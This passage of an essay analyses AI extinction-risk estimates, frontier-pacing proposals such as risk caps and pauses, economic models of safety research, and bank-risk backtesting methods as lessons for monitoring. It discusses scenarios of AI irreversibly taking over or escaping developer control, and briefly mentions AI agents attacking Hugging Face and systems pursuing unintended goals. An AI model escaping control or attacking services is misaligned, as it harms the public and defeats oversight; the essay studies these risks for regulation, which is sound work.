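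By contrast, the law professor Matthew Tokson argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that governments have long regulated risks they could not calculate, including those from climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. He thinks a principle forbidding restrictions based on beliefs that reasonable people reject would invalidate many existing laws. He is right that governments often act without a precise probability, as they did with the social cost of carbon and the Montreal Protocol, but in those cases officials at least had a physical theory of how the damage would occur.

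Tokson also argues that there is something to base an estimate on. He divides extinction by AI into three parts, each with some precedent. Machines already surpass people in narrow fields such as chess, AI systems have pursued goals their makers did not intend, and humans and invasive animals have wiped out less capable species. Multiplying the probabilities of the three parts gives the probability of extinction.

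Dividing the problem makes an estimate easier to criticise but does not make it precise. If each of the three probabilities could be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent, their product could be anywhere from 0.1 to 12.5 percent, a range about as wide as that among the AI experts in the tournament. Each probability must also assume that the earlier parts have happened, and the precedents do not quite match that condition. The fate of a flightless bird on an island with rats is some evidence about being outcompeted, but not much evidence about a species that designed its competitor and may have kept some control over it.

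Tokson recommends maximin, the worst-case choice described earlier, when a technology carries a non-trivial risk of catastrophe. The usual objection is that maximin ignores how likely the worst case is. It also favours neither option if extinction remains possible both with regulation and without it, because the worst outcomes are then equal. To prefer regulation, one has to believe that it makes extinction less likely, which is a claim about probabilities. Tokson supports this claim by citing a survey in which, he writes, most AI experts gave a 10 percent or higher chance of extinction or something equivalent. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had a median of 3 percent, so what experts appear to believe depends on which experts one asks.

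### Unreliability cuts both ways

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the estimates and also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied beneath their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader agreed that good policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but added that they should also help if it is high.

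The objection succeeds against their claim about restrictions, which needs a separate argument that they promised for a later essay. It is less effective against their main conclusion, which rests on a burden of proof. In their view, people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their probabilities and answer the suspicion that the numbers are inflated, while people who want to leave AI alone have no such duty. This is a principle about the use of state power, and data on forecasting cannot confirm or refute it. Someone who thinks AI companies are imposing a risk on the public without its consent would place the burden on the companies.

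A second reader noted that a single probability of extinction does not show how much a rule would reduce the risk, which is a problem for both sides. For an asteroid, we can calculate the risk if nobody acts and then ask how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no natural baseline like this, because companies already work to make their products controllable, partly for commercial reasons. Two people may both estimate 5 percent when one assumes strong regulation and the other assumes none, and they would then disagree about what regulation could achieve.

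The importance of the dispute over the probability depends on how burdensome the rule is. Suppose a rule would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, a figure invented for illustration. On the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent, the rule is worth having if extinction would be at least 2,600 times as bad as the rule's burden. On the AI experts' median of 3 percent, 330 times is enough. A light duty to report serious incidents would be worth having on either estimate if it reduced the risk by that much. A long halt to AI development would be far more burdensome, and people could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about it if they disagree about the probability of extinction, how bad extinction would be compared with the burden of a halt, or how much a halt would reduce the risk.

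## Simulation models used to design limits on AI development

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on a probability of extinction. A 2026 proposal would do so by setting a monthly limit on the probability of extinction that each AI company may create. The proposal is part of a wider effort to "pace the frontier", or slow the arrival of AI systems more capable than today's best. Economists have built mathematical models of what such limits could achieve, and officials will have to decide how much to trust these models.

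### Proposals to pace the frontier

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* came out in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter on the subject. It presents four options, with numbers the group offers as examples.

| Option | Example | What auditors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
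| Minimum shares of compute | 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for published safety research | How each company uses its compute, and what it publishes |
| Lag on research models | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Which models do the research |
| Risk cap | Each company creates less than 1 percent existential risk a month | The risk itself |

The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best of the four if governments can run it well, because a company could then advance quickly whenever it had good evidence of safety. But independent assessors would have to quantify the risk under heavy pressure from the companies, and a government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. METR's existing risk report on AI companies contains no such estimate, and one would be hard to check.

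A company running at the cap of 1 percent a month has about an 11 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹²) of causing a catastrophe within a year. If three companies each run at the cap, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe within a year is about 30 percent. The AI Futures Project itself calls the threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with the one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft.

The figure comes from guesses about a "takeoff period". This period begins when an AI, which the group calls the Automated Coder, can fully automate software engineering. It ends when an AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. In the group's example, the period would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. A well-run cap might reduce that chance to about 40 percent without letting China overtake the United States. For three companies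 over 18 months, that is roughly 1 percent per company per month. But a cap that works by slowing development makes the period longer. Over 30 months, an average of 1 percent per company per month would add up to a 59 percent chance of takeover, and keeping the total to 40 percent would require an average of about 0.6 percent.

A month later, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He believes "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He proposes independent evaluators inside each company, then limits agreed among companies in democracies, then agreements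 with other governments.

Amodei wrote in a second essay on 30 November that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. The AI Futures Project's example lag is about twenty times as long. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how little this was. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The think tank IFP would instead set thresholds for automated AI research and shift resources away from it only after a company exceeded one.

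Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much safety a year of research can buy. One of the economic models is about exactly this quantity.

### A ceiling and a deadline

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the danger in any month and a deadline by which each level of capability will arrive, set at 12 months after it would have arrived at full speed. The deadline accounts for competition from a foreign rival, since the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted development.

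In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S. Together they determine the hazard rate, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

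The term h(F) is the danger of operating a model of capability F for a month, and k(F) × speed is the danger of training the next, stronger one. Slower development spreads the same advances over more months, so it increases the total danger from operating models but leaves the total danger from training stronger ones unchanged. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both dangers, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard rate.

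With no safety knowledge, simply operating the final model would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, or roughly a 9 percent chance of catastrophe each day. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, about 1.6 percent each. The main calculation takes four steps:

2.82 / 0.0492 ≈ 57, so safety research must cut the hazard 57-fold.

log₂ 57 ≈ 5.8, so it must halve the hazard 5.8 times.

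5.8 halvings × 2.9 months each ≈ 17.2 months.

17.2 / 30 ≈ 0.57.

The 2.9 months assume that the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research. The 30 months are the 18 that development takes at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings take 34 months and the regulator must break one of the promises. The break-even point is 0.57 times the assumed productivity. Below that point, the laboratory cannot learn enough in time, however it orders research and development. A ceiling of exactly 1 percent for each company would raise the minimum from 17 months to 19 and the break-even point to 0.64.

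Even 0.57 is too low, because it leaves no compute for building the more capable models. The best policy Gan shows to work needs 0.69. Under this policy, the laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety research while its compute quadruples, then follows the original development path a year late. With four times the compute, it needs only an eighth of the total for capability research instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety. Customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan does not know whether any policy can keep both promises with a value between 0.57 and 0.69.

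At a productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance is this low because the hazard rate reaches the ceiling only at the very end. A laboratory that ran at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than the 75 percent the exercise is meant to avoid.

### Where the numbers came from

Gan is candid that the inputs are judgements, mostly the AI Futures Project's, and not estimates from data.

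| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75 percent | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe under a risk cap | 40 percent | AI Futures Project |
| Time a rival needs to catch up | 12 months | AI Futures Project |
| Danger that falls in the upper half of the capability range | Three quarters | Gan's choice |
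| Safety learning that needs no dedicated compute | Half of the usual rate | Gan's choice |
| Hazard removed by a month of ordinary safety research | 8.3 percent | Fitted to the other inputs |

Nobody has measured the quantity in the last row, and everything else depends on it. Gan infers it from the drop from 75 to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project did not say how a cap would achieve that drop, so he treats the cap as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual 5 percent of compute and total compute standing still. If safety knowledge grows at a rate m, a pause of d months leaves a total hazard of:

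0.00235 × (1 − e^(−md)) / m + 1.386 × e^(−md)

The total hazard is the danger of waiting, which is small because the early model is not very dangerous, plus the danger of the development that follows. A total of 1.386 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and a total of 0.511 to 40 percent. For a 12-month pause to bring the total to 0.511, each month of research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard (m = 0.086).

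If the AI Futures Project had guessed a cap of 60 percent instead of 40, the same fitting would give a monthly reduction of only 3.6 percent. With the ceiling unchanged, the minimum learning time would then be over 31 months, and it would be impossible to keep both promises. The group wrote its post in about a week and offered its figures "for the sake of example".

The same formula helps explain the dispute between Amodei and Lifland, though neither argued from it. To reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 5 percent, a laboratory would have to pause for about 47 months if it used 5 percent of its compute for safety research, but only about 15 months if it used all of it. "A year or two" and "many years" could therefore both be right, depending on how much compute companies devote to safety research during the pause. If safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes,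 even 15 months with all compute devoted to it would be far too short.

The break-even point of 0.57 depends on how the ceiling is set. Gan reran the model with the most disputed input, the chance of catastrophe at full speed, set to 25, 10 and 5 percent. The break-even point did not move because he also lowered the ceiling in proportion each time. A ceiling written into law would stay fixed. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and the original ceiling, the hazard would have to fall only 12-fold, and the break-even point would be about 0.35.

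### When slowing down adds danger

In Gan's model, whether slower AI development is safer depends on what happens during the extra time. If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares of compute that delay the end of the takeoff period by a year raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models operate for longer. A lag on research models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes late, when the models are most dangerous.

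An immediate 12-month pause lowers it by 4.7 points even if researchers learn nothing, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory then moves faster through the most dangerous levels, spending less time at each. Gan assumes that the danger of advancing rises in proportion to speed. If a sudden jump in capability is more dangerous than this assumption implies, the pause could make things worse. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about unused compute building up under an international agreement that later collapses.

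The two also differ on when to slow down. The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late in the takeoff period, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. Gan compares starting dates for a 12-month pause in which the compute for capability research goes to safety instead.

| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Chance at the best start |
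|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting to pause helps noticeably only if better models make safety research more productive and early lessons also lose their value. Even then, waiting adds about three percentage points, while losing half the early knowledge subtracts about fifteen. So the date of the pause seems less important than whether lessons from today's models will apply to much stronger ones. Researchers could begin to test this by checking whether a safeguard developed on one generation of models still works on the next.

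Gan also compared the rules under ten versions of how safety research might work, adjusting each rule to cause the same one-year delay. Minimum shares of compute lowered the chance of catastrophe in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The effect of a risk ceiling ranged from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase. The ceiling, which the AI Futures Project prefers, was therefore less dependable in this model. However, Gan's version of it only slows development and moves the freed compute to safety. It leaves out the safer designs and better monitoring that the group hopes a ceiling would encourage.

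### Who should pay for safety research

A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), helps separate the conclusions that depend on the guessed level of danger from those that do not. It examines whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. In the model, the regulator caps customers' loss of service at the equivalent of about two months' worth in the main example.

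If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, taking the compute from customers, and more of it early on, reduces it to 51 percent. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, the same policy reduces it to 14 percent. The policy roughly halves the total hazard in both cases (from 1.386 to 0.71 and from 0.288 to 0.15), though an official could hardly treat 51 and 14 percent as the same finding. Those percentages differ mainly because the starting guesses do. The halving also depends on the fitted productivity of safety research.

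The starting guess does not affect whether compute should come from customers or capability research, because a lower guess shrinks the benefits of both sources in the same proportion. Cutting capability research delays the finished system and all the services it would provide. The loss from that delay depends on how much of the laboratory's compute customers can use once capability research is over. Taking compute from customers loses less value if they can then use more than 63.5 percent, but below that share capability research should give up some compute too.

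Other assumptions do change this threshold. It rises if capability research starts with a larger share of compute, because a given cut then causes less delay, and if much safety progress needs no dedicated compute, because that progress benefits from extra time. It also rises if customers lose more from each further cut in service, or if the regulator lets them lose more in total. Allowing them to lose three times as much lifts the threshold above 100 percent, and taking compute from capability research then causes the smaller loss however much compute customers could use later.

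Uncertainty about these quantities is easier to deal with because a regulator can look some of them up. Gan assumes that half of compute goes to capability research and calculates that the answer reverses when that share exceeds 64 percent. One leading laboratory's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If most of that is capability research, Gan's main example gives the wrong answer for that company, and an auditor could establish this without forecasting a catastrophe.

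Gan also has the regulator choose fixed shares by minimax regret before learning how safety research works. Committing early makes the outcome only slightly worse unless safety research also speeds up capability. The AI Futures Project considers this a real difficulty because most research probably mixes safety and capability work.

### Speed limits that change with the evidence

Gan's regulator knows how dangerous each model is but not how productive safety research will be. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, instead assume that nobody knows whether the technology is dangerous, though the company may know more than the regulator.

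The proposed rule is an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator sets a maximum level for the technology, such as the scale of a model or of its deployment. The company may go up to the limit without charge but may not exceed it. The regulator revises the limit as evidence arrives, whether from wider use of the technology or from the passage of time. Each limit equals the level the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly.

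A policy's worst case is the combination of what the company knows and what it wants that turns out worst for society. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy has a better worst case than this speed limit. They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still have reason to follow later. Under other policies, the regulator could be tempted to change the terms once the company had acted on them.

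An invented example shows why a simple limit is enough. Expanding an AI system brings society a gain of 10 if the system is safe and a loss of 20 if it is dangerous. The company receives the whole gain but bears only half of the loss. Society should want the expansion if the chance that the system is safe is above two thirds, while the company wants it if that chance is above one half. The company is therefore sometimes too eager to expand but never too cautious. If it stays below the limit, it has probably learned something worrying, and society benefits from its restraint, so the regulator does not need to find out what the company knows.

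This argument requires companies to be more willing to gamble than society is. That seems true of firms in a race, but a company afraid of lawsuits might hold back a useful product, and a speed limit would not prevent that. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that the technology is either good or bad, that nobody can reverse its growth, and that the regulator can measure its level and enforce a limit on it. The regulator must also know what it would do in the company's place, which requires estimating the probability that the technology is dangerous and putting a value on the gains and losses. The theorems therefore help determine the form of the rule but not how strict it should be, which Koh and Sanguanmoo leave to democratic debate.

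Researchers can also make a dangerous technology safer during a delay. Koh and Sanguanmoo say their results still hold if a dangerous technology becomes safe at some rate over time. To set an actual limit, a regulator would need to know that rate. It is much the same quantity as the productivity of safety research in Gan's model, and neither has been measured.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists "a speed limit to prevent full RSI" among the principles for legislation in Amodei's second essay. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A fixed wait of 14 days resembles an adaptive one only if Anthropic changes its length as it learns more.

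Learning about a technology's risks can be a reason to adopt it more slowly or more quickly, depending on how people learn. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) studied a technology whose risks become clearer over time, and concluded that adoption should be gradual. Joshua Gans (2025) studied one whose harms people discover by using it, and concluded that learning in that case generally favours faster adoption.

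Delay and limited early release can each be the better choice, depending on whether study can reveal a technology's dangers. For example, a technology might have an 80 percent chance of being safe and bringing a gain of 10 in its first year, and a 20 percent chance of being dangerous and causing a loss of 100. If a year of study would show which is true, waiting gives up an expected gain of 8 but avoids an expected loss of 20, so waiting is better. If only use can reveal the danger, a year's delay provides no information. Releasing the technology at a tenth of full scale would show whether it is dangerous, with an expected loss of 2 and an expected gain of 0.8.

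AI developers learn both by studying existing models and by using them. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", meaning that researchers can learn a great deal without building stronger ones, which supports slowing down. But he also cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which people learned about because somebody was running capable agents. The case for small trials assumes that damage stays in proportion to the scale of use. This is reasonable for a faulty medical chatbot but much less so for a system that might escape its developer's control, because a single copy could cause great damage.

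### Hidden premises and borrowed precision

Models like these are useful because they expose assumptions that people may not notice they are making. An official who relies on intuition about slowing AI also makes assumptions about the quantities in these models, but nobody else can inspect them. In one post, the AI Futures Project proposed a monthly risk cap and estimated that the United States could gain at most about a year by slowing down alone. Gan's calculation shows that a year may be too short to keep to such a cap, and identifies the quantity that determines whether it is. It also shows that a slowdown without productive safety research can increase the danger. Gan provides an interactive version for readers who want to change the inputs.

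The models' outputs look more reliable than their inputs. Gan's abstract gives a catastrophe risk of 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, in "a calibrated scenario". To economists, "calibrated" means only that he chose parameters to make the model reproduce certain targets, which here are another group's guesses. A reader could easily think it means the model has a record of accuracy. Gan also describes his ceiling of 1.6 percent per company as close to the AI Futures Project's 1 percent. Both figures come from the same guesses, so, like the agreement among climate damage estimates, their similarity is not independent confirmation.

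Pindyck's complaint about the damage functions in climate models applies with greater force here. Economists at least had data on mild warming, whereas Gan has no observations at any level of capability from which to estimate the hazard of losing control, and his formula for how it rises is simply a choice. No backtest is possible either. (He reports using Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the simulation code, and checking the output himself. An independent rerun would at least catch ordinary mistakes.)

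The qualitative results of these simulations are more useful to regulators than the specific figures. It would be a mistake to write 0.57 or 8 percent into a regulation, or to reject a slowdown because a simulation shows it adding 5.4 points of risk. A regulator who promises both a risk ceiling and a limit on delay should state in advance which takes priority if safety research is less productive than expected. If the ceiling has priority, the delay in Gan's model grows from 12 months to 25 when research is half as productive as assumed, and to 52 when it is a quarter as productive. If the deadline has priority, the public bears the extra risk, which won't be visible from the schedule.

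## Finding and correcting errors that appear late

A safety rule based on too low an estimate of the risk of a rare disaster can look right for a long time. The two estimates discussed earlier put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 and 1.5 percent. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97 percent at the lower figure and 86 percent at the higher one, so such a decade is only 1.13 times as likely if the lower figure is right. An official who began the decade thinking the two figures equally likely should end it only 53 percent confident in the lower one.

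It would take about 247 years without an epidemic to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. A single epidemic would favour the higher figure by 5 to 1, but a regulator who waited for that evidence would act too late to prevent the epidemic.

The wait is shorter for more common events. Suppose the two views of the danger also predict a less serious event that is a hundred times as common, with one view putting it at 0.3 times a year and the other at 1.5. Two and a half years without such an event would then favour the lower rate by 20 to 1. Regulators who want to catch an error early therefore need to track events that happen often.

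### The Basel traffic-light test

Bank supervisors have many outcomes to check forecasts against, because a bank's trading positions gain or lose money every working day. Many banks forecast their "value at risk", a loss that they should exceed on only 1 percent of days. Each bank calculates this figure itself, and a lower figure reduces the capital it must hold, so it has a reason to underestimate.

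The backtest for these forecasts comes from *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervision. A supervisor counts the breaches, or days on which the loss exceeded the limit, over the last 250 trading days. An accurate model should average 2.5 breaches. Up to four breaches put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

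The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, the current version, gives the probabilities behind these boundaries.

| True share of days with a breach | Green (0 to 4) | Yellow (5 to 9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2 percent | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3 percent | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
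| 5 percent | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A supervisor who rejected every model with five or more breaches would reject about one accurate model in nine and accept 44 percent of the models that breach twice as often as they should. Moving the cut-off reduces one error and increases the other, so the committee uses the yellow zone for results that could come from either an accurate model or an inaccurate one.

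In the 1996 version, the supervisor multiplied the bank's risk figure by three to set its capital requirement. A yellow result normally raised the multiplier to between 3.4 and 3.85, unless the bank could show that its model was sound. A red result raised the multiplier to four almost automatically. The Basel Committee accepted that the test was statistically weak but preferred it to relying on a supervisor's judgement alone.

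### What the test missed before 2008

The probabilities in the table assume that a breach on one day makes a breach on the next no more likely. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, checked the daily records of five large US banks and found that this assumption failed badly. Most of the banks had almost no breaches before June 2007. During the financial crisis, three of the five breached on 2.7 to 4 percent of days, one on 5 percent, and one on 10 percent.

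Over the whole period, only one bank's breach rate differed significantly from 1 percent, because years with few breaches and years with many roughly averaged out. A simple count over all the years would therefore have passed four of the five models, but a test for clustering rejected all five.

The banks estimated risk from one to five years of past market movements, so calm years kept their limits low for months after markets became volatile. A statistical model that reacts faster to large gains and losses had fewer breaches during the crisis, and those breaches did not cluster. The banks' limits were also too cautious before the crisis, roughly twice as high as their results justified. The models looked so safe partly because banks counted fees as trading income, which hid some losses.

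Supervisors treated very few breaches as a good result. The Swiss bank UBS had none from 1998 until the third quarter of 2007, when it had 16, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*. If days were independent, an accurate model would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of going eight years without a breach. Those years in the green zone were strong evidence that the model was wrong, but it overstated the risk of loss, which worried nobody. Lehman Brothers, which collapsed a year later, reported three breaches of a 5 percent limit in one quarter of 2007, about as many as an accurate model would produce.

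Even a perfect test of daily losses might not have exposed UBS's largest risk. By 2007 the bank held $50 billion of "super senior" mortgage securities, the slices that would be last to lose money if borrowers defaulted. Because they had the highest credit rating, UBS treated them as adding nothing to value at risk, and they did not appear in key internal reports. These securities became the largest source of the $42.8 billion that UBS wrote off by mid-2008. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) adds that senior managers did not see positions the bank considered hedged, including some where the hedge covered only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses. The bank ran stress tests, but it had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic.

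An AI regulator could make the same mistake by relying on a model that counts frequent, minor incidents but leaves out the route to a catastrophe. The count might be accurate every year until the catastrophe happened. A review of the financial crisis quoted by Di Francesco and colleagues concluded that mathematical sophistication had ended up "providing false assurance" that banks could ignore other warning signs. UBS had such a warning from its own research analysts, who were publishing evidence that the mortgage market was deteriorating, although they did not expect the top-rated securities to suffer.

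### Continuous monitoring

The Basel test uses the past year of data, but supervisors repeat it every quarter. An accurate model has a 10.8 percent chance of leaving the green zone in one year, and a 43 percent chance of doing so at least once in five separate years. Anyone who keeps repeating an ordinary statistical test will eventually get an alarm, even if the model is accurate. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) links much of the recent trouble with unreproducible scientific results to researchers who check their data repeatedly in this way.

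Waiting until a fixed date to check forecasts can hide errors. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, imagine a weather forecaster whose predictions are too high for half a year and too low for the other half. At the end of the year, the errors cancel and the forecasts look fine.

Their solution uses e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number that an analyst calculates from each new outcome and that averages at most 1 if the forecast is right. It resembles the payout from a fair $1 bet against the forecast. A gambler who starts with $1 and reinvests everything has a fortune equal to the product of all the e-values so far. If the forecast is right, the chance that this fortune ever reaches $20 is at most 5 percent, however often anyone checks. More generally, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α.

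Suppose a rule assumes a 10 percent chance of a serious AI security incident in any month, and the regulator suspects the true figure is 30 percent. In a betting test of the rule's assumption, a month with an incident multiplies the fortune by 0.3/0.1, or 3. A month without one multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the 10 percent assumption is right, the average multiplier is (0.1 × 3) + (0.9 × 0.7/0.9), which equals 1.

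| Month | Incident | Product of e-values | Same product, never below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.78 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 2.3 | 3 |
| 3 | No | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 4 | Yes | 5.4 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | 16.3 | 21 |
| 6 | No | 12.7 | 16.3 |
| 7 | Yes | 38.1 | 49 |

The product passes 20 in month 7, so the regulator can reject the 10 percent assumption without having chosen that date beforehand. But a test planned for exactly seven months would have given stronger evidence, because four or more incidents in that time have only a 0.3 percent chance if the assumption is right. The method can also be slow. If the true figure is 30 percent, the product takes about two years on average to reach 20.

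The last column is a cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, a method that hospitals use to monitor surgeons. The chart normally adds logarithms instead of multiplying, but the result is the same. Unlike the e-value product, the chart never falls below its starting point. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgical performance, explains that this lets the chart detect worsening performance quickly even after a run of good results.

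If the seven months in the table follow a year without incidents, the product of e-values has already fallen to 0.05 when they begin, and the four incidents raise it only to 1.9. The CUSUM still passes 20 in the fifth month. But it has no 5 percent guarantee, because a chart that keeps returning to its starting point will eventually give a false alarm. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes how designers choose the limit by balancing the average time to a false alarm against the average time to a real one. In this example, false alarms would occur about once every 20 years.

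Whether a chart raises an alarm also depends on its design. In *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons*, a standard chart of one surgeon's operating times raised no alarms, while a second design raised four, the first after 52 operations.

A regulator can also bet that a forecast is too pessimistic. Suppose a Swiss supervisor had bet that UBS's losses would exceed the limit on 0.5 percent of days, rather than the 1 percent forecast. Each day without a breach would have multiplied the supervisor's fortune by 0.995/0.99, so it would have reached 20 times its starting value after 595 trading days, less than two and a half years. This would have shown that the model did not describe the bank's results years before the losses began, although it would not have revealed the mortgage securities.

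A falling product is harder to interpret than a rising one. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) points out that the forecasts may be sound or may have started to err in a new way the bet does not cover. For example, an analyst who bets only that there will be more incidents than forecast will miss the error in a model that correctly predicts their number but underestimates their size. Bank regulators have partly addressed this by moving from value at risk to expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. According to *On E-Backtesting* (2026), older tests of expected shortfall often need restrictive assumptions or a fixed number of days, and e-values avoid both. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) adapts the method for banks that report only expected shortfall and tests it on daily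 NASDAQ data.

### Getting evidence earlier

A regulator could estimate the risk of an epidemic by counting lesser events that might lead to one, such as attempts to obtain dangerous genetic material or laboratory accidents that infect a worker. Suppose that three such events happen each year on average, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an epidemic. The yearly risk is then about 0.3 percent. With 15 events a year and the same chance of escalation, it would be about 1.5 percent. The regulator could distinguish these two rates using a single year's count. Choosing the higher rate if there are nine or more events, and the lower rate otherwise, would be wrong less than 4 percent of the time, whichever rate is true.

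But the risk would also be 1.5 percent if there were three events a year and each had a one in 200 chance of causing an epidemic. The error would then be in the chance of escalation, and counting events would not reveal it. Success in forecasting an intermediate event carries over to the rare one only if both depend on the same uncertain quantity.

It may also not carry over for other reasons. Ordinary criminals may tell us little about the few people who want to cause mass death. Safeguards that work separately in minor incidents may fail together in a severe one, as mortgages from different parts of the United States did. A forecaster can be good at short-term questions but not long-term ones, and the 2022 tournament found no connection between the two. Better reporting also raises the count of near misses even when the danger has not risen, so a regulator needs a measure of reporting effort,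 such as the number of audits, to interpret the trend.

When a quantity must come from expert judgement, it helps to test the experts. In Roger Cooke's method, each expert answers test questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives three numbers: a value the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a median, and a value the truth has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time.

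The analyst measures the mismatch between the expected and actual shares of answers in each range as 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ), where N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the expected share in range i and sᵢ is the actual share. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst can give zero weight to experts whose calibration is too poor.

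Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For the first, the true answers fall in the four ranges 0, 5, 4 and 1 times, which gives a mismatch of 1.5 and a calibration score of 0.68. The second is overconfident, with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, which give a mismatch of 15 and a score of 0.002. The first expert gets more than 100 times the weight of the second, even if the second's information score is three times as high, whereas a plain average would weight them equally.

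As with Brier scores, a result based on ten questions depends a lot on luck, but the choice of questions is a bigger worry. An expert on influenza may deserve a high weight on questions about viruses but not on questions about what terrorists want, and a harm forecast depends on both. Analysts could choose separate test questions for each step from capability to damage and weight each expert differently at each step.

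Planned experiments are a convenient source of test questions. If researchers collect forecasts before the results come out, as they did for the laboratory trial with novices, they can see whose expectations were wrong. Collecting them beforehand matters because many people, after a surprising result, remember having expected it.

These checks work only if someone keeps the original forecasts with their dates, exact wording and, for a model, its code and inputs. Without the old assessments of northern cod, fisheries scientists could not have seen that they kept lowering their estimates. A forecaster who replaces an old number on a web page removes the evidence of a mistake, often with no bad intention. The record should also include abandoned forecasts, because otherwise the average score covers only those that still looked good enough to keep.

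### Forecasts that change their own outcome

When a warning prompts action, it is unfair to score it as if people had ignored it, as the headline projection of Report 9 showed. If a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack next year, companies may respond by fixing the weakness it would exploit. If no attack then happens, nobody can tell from that alone whether the warning worked or was wrong from the start.

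A forecast can also make its own outcome more likely. Some economists have argued that bank risk models did this, because rising risk estimates could force many banks to sell at once, which would make markets more volatile. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the five banks' estimates moved together in the crisis, but mostly because they all rose slowly over several months. They doubt that such slow changes could have produced the strong feedback these economists feared.

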